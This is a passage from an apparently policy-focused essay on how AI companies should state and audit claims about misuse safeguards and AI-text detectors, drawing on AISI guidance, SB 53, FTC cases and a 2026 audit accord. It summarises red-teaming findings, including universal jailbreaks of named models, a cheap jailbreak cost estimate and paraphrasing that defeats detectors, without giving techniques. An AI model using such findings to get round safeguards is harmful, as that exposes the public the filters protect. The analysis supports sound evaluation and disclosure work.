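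It also recommends reporting success rates for attackers of different strengths instead of a single number. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if the measured success rate levels off well below 100%, the test is probably faulty. For a chatbot filter, the equivalent measure of strength would be the number of attempts. A filter that blocks 99% of independent attempts would still let through about 63% of attackers who each tried a hundred times.

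The UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) describes five steps for developers. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards it plans to use, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to check them again after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. The first step is especially useful for judging claims because it sets the standard before anyone knows the results. OpenAI, by contrast, had never published the accuracy goals that its withdrawn text classifier reportedly missed.

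Neither document sets a passing score, and Anthropic's draft severity scale rates individual jailbreaks, not whole safeguards. Still, the guidance could already affect what the law requires. Experts have known since at least 2018 that static tests are a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists determined attackers. A company that advertised protection against such attackers based on static tests alone would have trouble arguing that its evidence met "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields", the wording used in the Workado order. This argument goes further than the Workado case, in which nobody was trying to fool the detector.

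### The audits due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

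A company can promise to audit model safety without promising to audit its public claims about it. An auditor could confirm that the company tests its filters and reports the results to its board, without comparing those results with the launch announcement. EY's audit of Facebook left a large gap. It found the moderation figures fairly stated by the company's chosen criteria, but those figures did not include the share of harmful posts that Facebook removed. Whether the new audits cover safeguard claims will depend on what each company asks its auditor to examine.

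The auditors' independence is another concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and so would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. But the question is still a good one, because in the Evolv case the FTC alleged that the company had helped shape a supposedly independent report.

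Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from California's SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise the extent of their involvement. To make the accord's audits useful to customers, the companies could ask the auditors to check every public figure about a safeguard against the underlying test records, and publish the scope of the audit with its result. The records that Workado has to keep would be a good model for what an auditor should see.

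### What a claim should state

Seven pieces of information would have prevented most of the misunderstandings in the earlier cases. A company with decent evidence already knows all of them.

| A claim should state | Case that shows why |
|---|---|
| The threat: what the safeguard is meant to stop, and who might try to get past it | AISI's experts needed five hours to break one model's biology safeguards but ten minutes for its other safeguards |
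| The version tested and the date | Retraining Perspective API halved the number of prompts it rated toxic in a well-known set |
| Both error rates, with the number and kind of items behind each | Facebook's 97% was a share of the posts it had removed, not of all hate speech |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and what access the testers had | AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards with inside information that ordinary attackers lack |
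| How much effort attackers made | Finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in 1,000 hours was weaker evidence than it sounded |
| Known limits | Meta mentioned heavy cropping only after Reuters had tested it |
| How the company will announce changes and withdrawal | OpenAI announced the end of its text classifier at the top of a six-month-old post |

Error rates matter most for detectors, while the threat and the attackers' effort matter most for filters. A company need not test everything. It could write "not tested against deliberate evasion", which would give a school more information than a general promise of reliability.

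Such a statement can be short. For an invented detector, it might read:

> A university team tested version 4.1 in May 2026. We paid the team, but it controlled its own report. On English student essays of at least 300 words, the detector wrongly flagged 12 of 4,000 human essays (0.3%) and missed 60 of 1,000 unedited essays from three AI models (6%). After one paraphrasing tool rewrote the AI essays, it missed 45%. We have not tested other languages. We will email customers before we change or withdraw the detector.

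A school could use these numbers to work out that about 86% of flags would be correct if 2% of its essays were AI-written, and 98% if 12% were. It would also know not to use the detector on essays in Spanish. An advertisement that promised "99% accuracy" would not give the school enough information to reach either conclusion.

A company that publishes the statement could still test on easy essays and describe them truthfully but vaguely, and few customers will do the arithmetic. The statement would help most if journalists, universities and rival companies used its details to repeat the test, but they would need access to the product. For restricted tools such as Anthropic's text-watermark detector, the most important item is therefore who tested the tool.

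### Would disclosure help attackers?

Publishing some details would help attackers. Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and exact thresholds or classifier scores make an automated search for jailbreaks easier. But none of the seven items requires a company to publish an attack. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so readers could learn how strong the safeguards were without learning how to get past them.

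Even a summary can help an attacker choose a target. FAR.AI's finding that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58 is as useful to criminals looking for a place to start as it is to customers deciding what to avoid. However, anyone willing to spend $58 could have found this out alone, while most customers would never have tried. The argument for secrecy is better when a weakness is expensive to find and the developer can fix it soon. Testers could then give the developer time to fix it before publishing the result.

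Confidential testing with a published summary handles most of the remaining cases. SB 53 already uses a version of this for large developers' safety documents. A company may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. For tests of safeguards, the testers should also control the summary's wording, so that the company can ask them to remove a dangerous detail but not an embarrassing result.

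Such a summary would have improved the argument over Fable 5. According to Moussouris, the security professionals who signed the letter against the government's order had not seen the Amazon report behind that order. A page describing what code the researchers used, what the model produced and which other models could do the same would have given them evidence to assess without revealing the technique.

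### Would strict rules keep useful tools off the market?

An imperfect safeguard, such as a watermark that catches only some fakes, can be worth having. If a company had to prove that a tool was nearly perfect before releasing it, it might release nothing. Small developers would suffer most because they can least afford large tests.

This objection is strong against rules about how good a tool must be, but fairly weak against rules about claims. Workado may still sell a detector that misses half of all AI text, as long as it doesn't advertise otherwise. Companies can also limit their claims to what they can afford to test. If a detector flags none of 300 suitable human texts, its maker can say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is under about 1%. Supporting GPTZero's advertised rate of 0.08% would take more than ten times as many texts. A small company could afford the smaller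 test and advertise only the 1% figure.

Adaptive tests cost more because they take hundreds of hours of skilled work. The FTC's policy allows for this by considering both the cost of evidence and the harm a false claim could do. A free experimental tool with a clear warning should need much less testing than a filter that a company cites to justify releasing a dangerous model.

### Would liability make companies say less?

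A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that penalties for misleading statements give AI companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. In the earlier cases, the most informative documents were often ones that companies published voluntarily, including Jigsaw's examples of its classifier's bias and OpenAI's account of AISI's results. The companies might not have published these if they had feared being sued over what they wrote.

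California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk, since an honest estimate that later proves wrong should not lead to a fine. Some risk remains because a company may not know in advance what a court will find reasonable. Companies can also protect themselves with vague language, such as "We make it difficult" in the companies' statements about children's safety features. Such language is safer for them than a precise figure, but it is almost as uninformative as silence.

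The best reply is to require some disclosure, so that saying nothing is no longer the safest choice. SB 53 does this in part by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. It does not specifically require error rates for the filters meant to reduce those risks, and it does not apply to ordinary detectors. The FTC's rule has the same gap, because it requires evidence only for the accuracy claims a company chooses to make.

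A reasonable compromise would require the seven items only from companies that present a tool as protection for the public or sell it to institutions that use it to judge people. In return, a company that published its results honestly and corrected them promptly would have a defence if they turned out to be wrong. It would still be liable for leaving out a bad result it knew about, which is roughly what the FTC accused Workado of doing with the students' 53.2% result.
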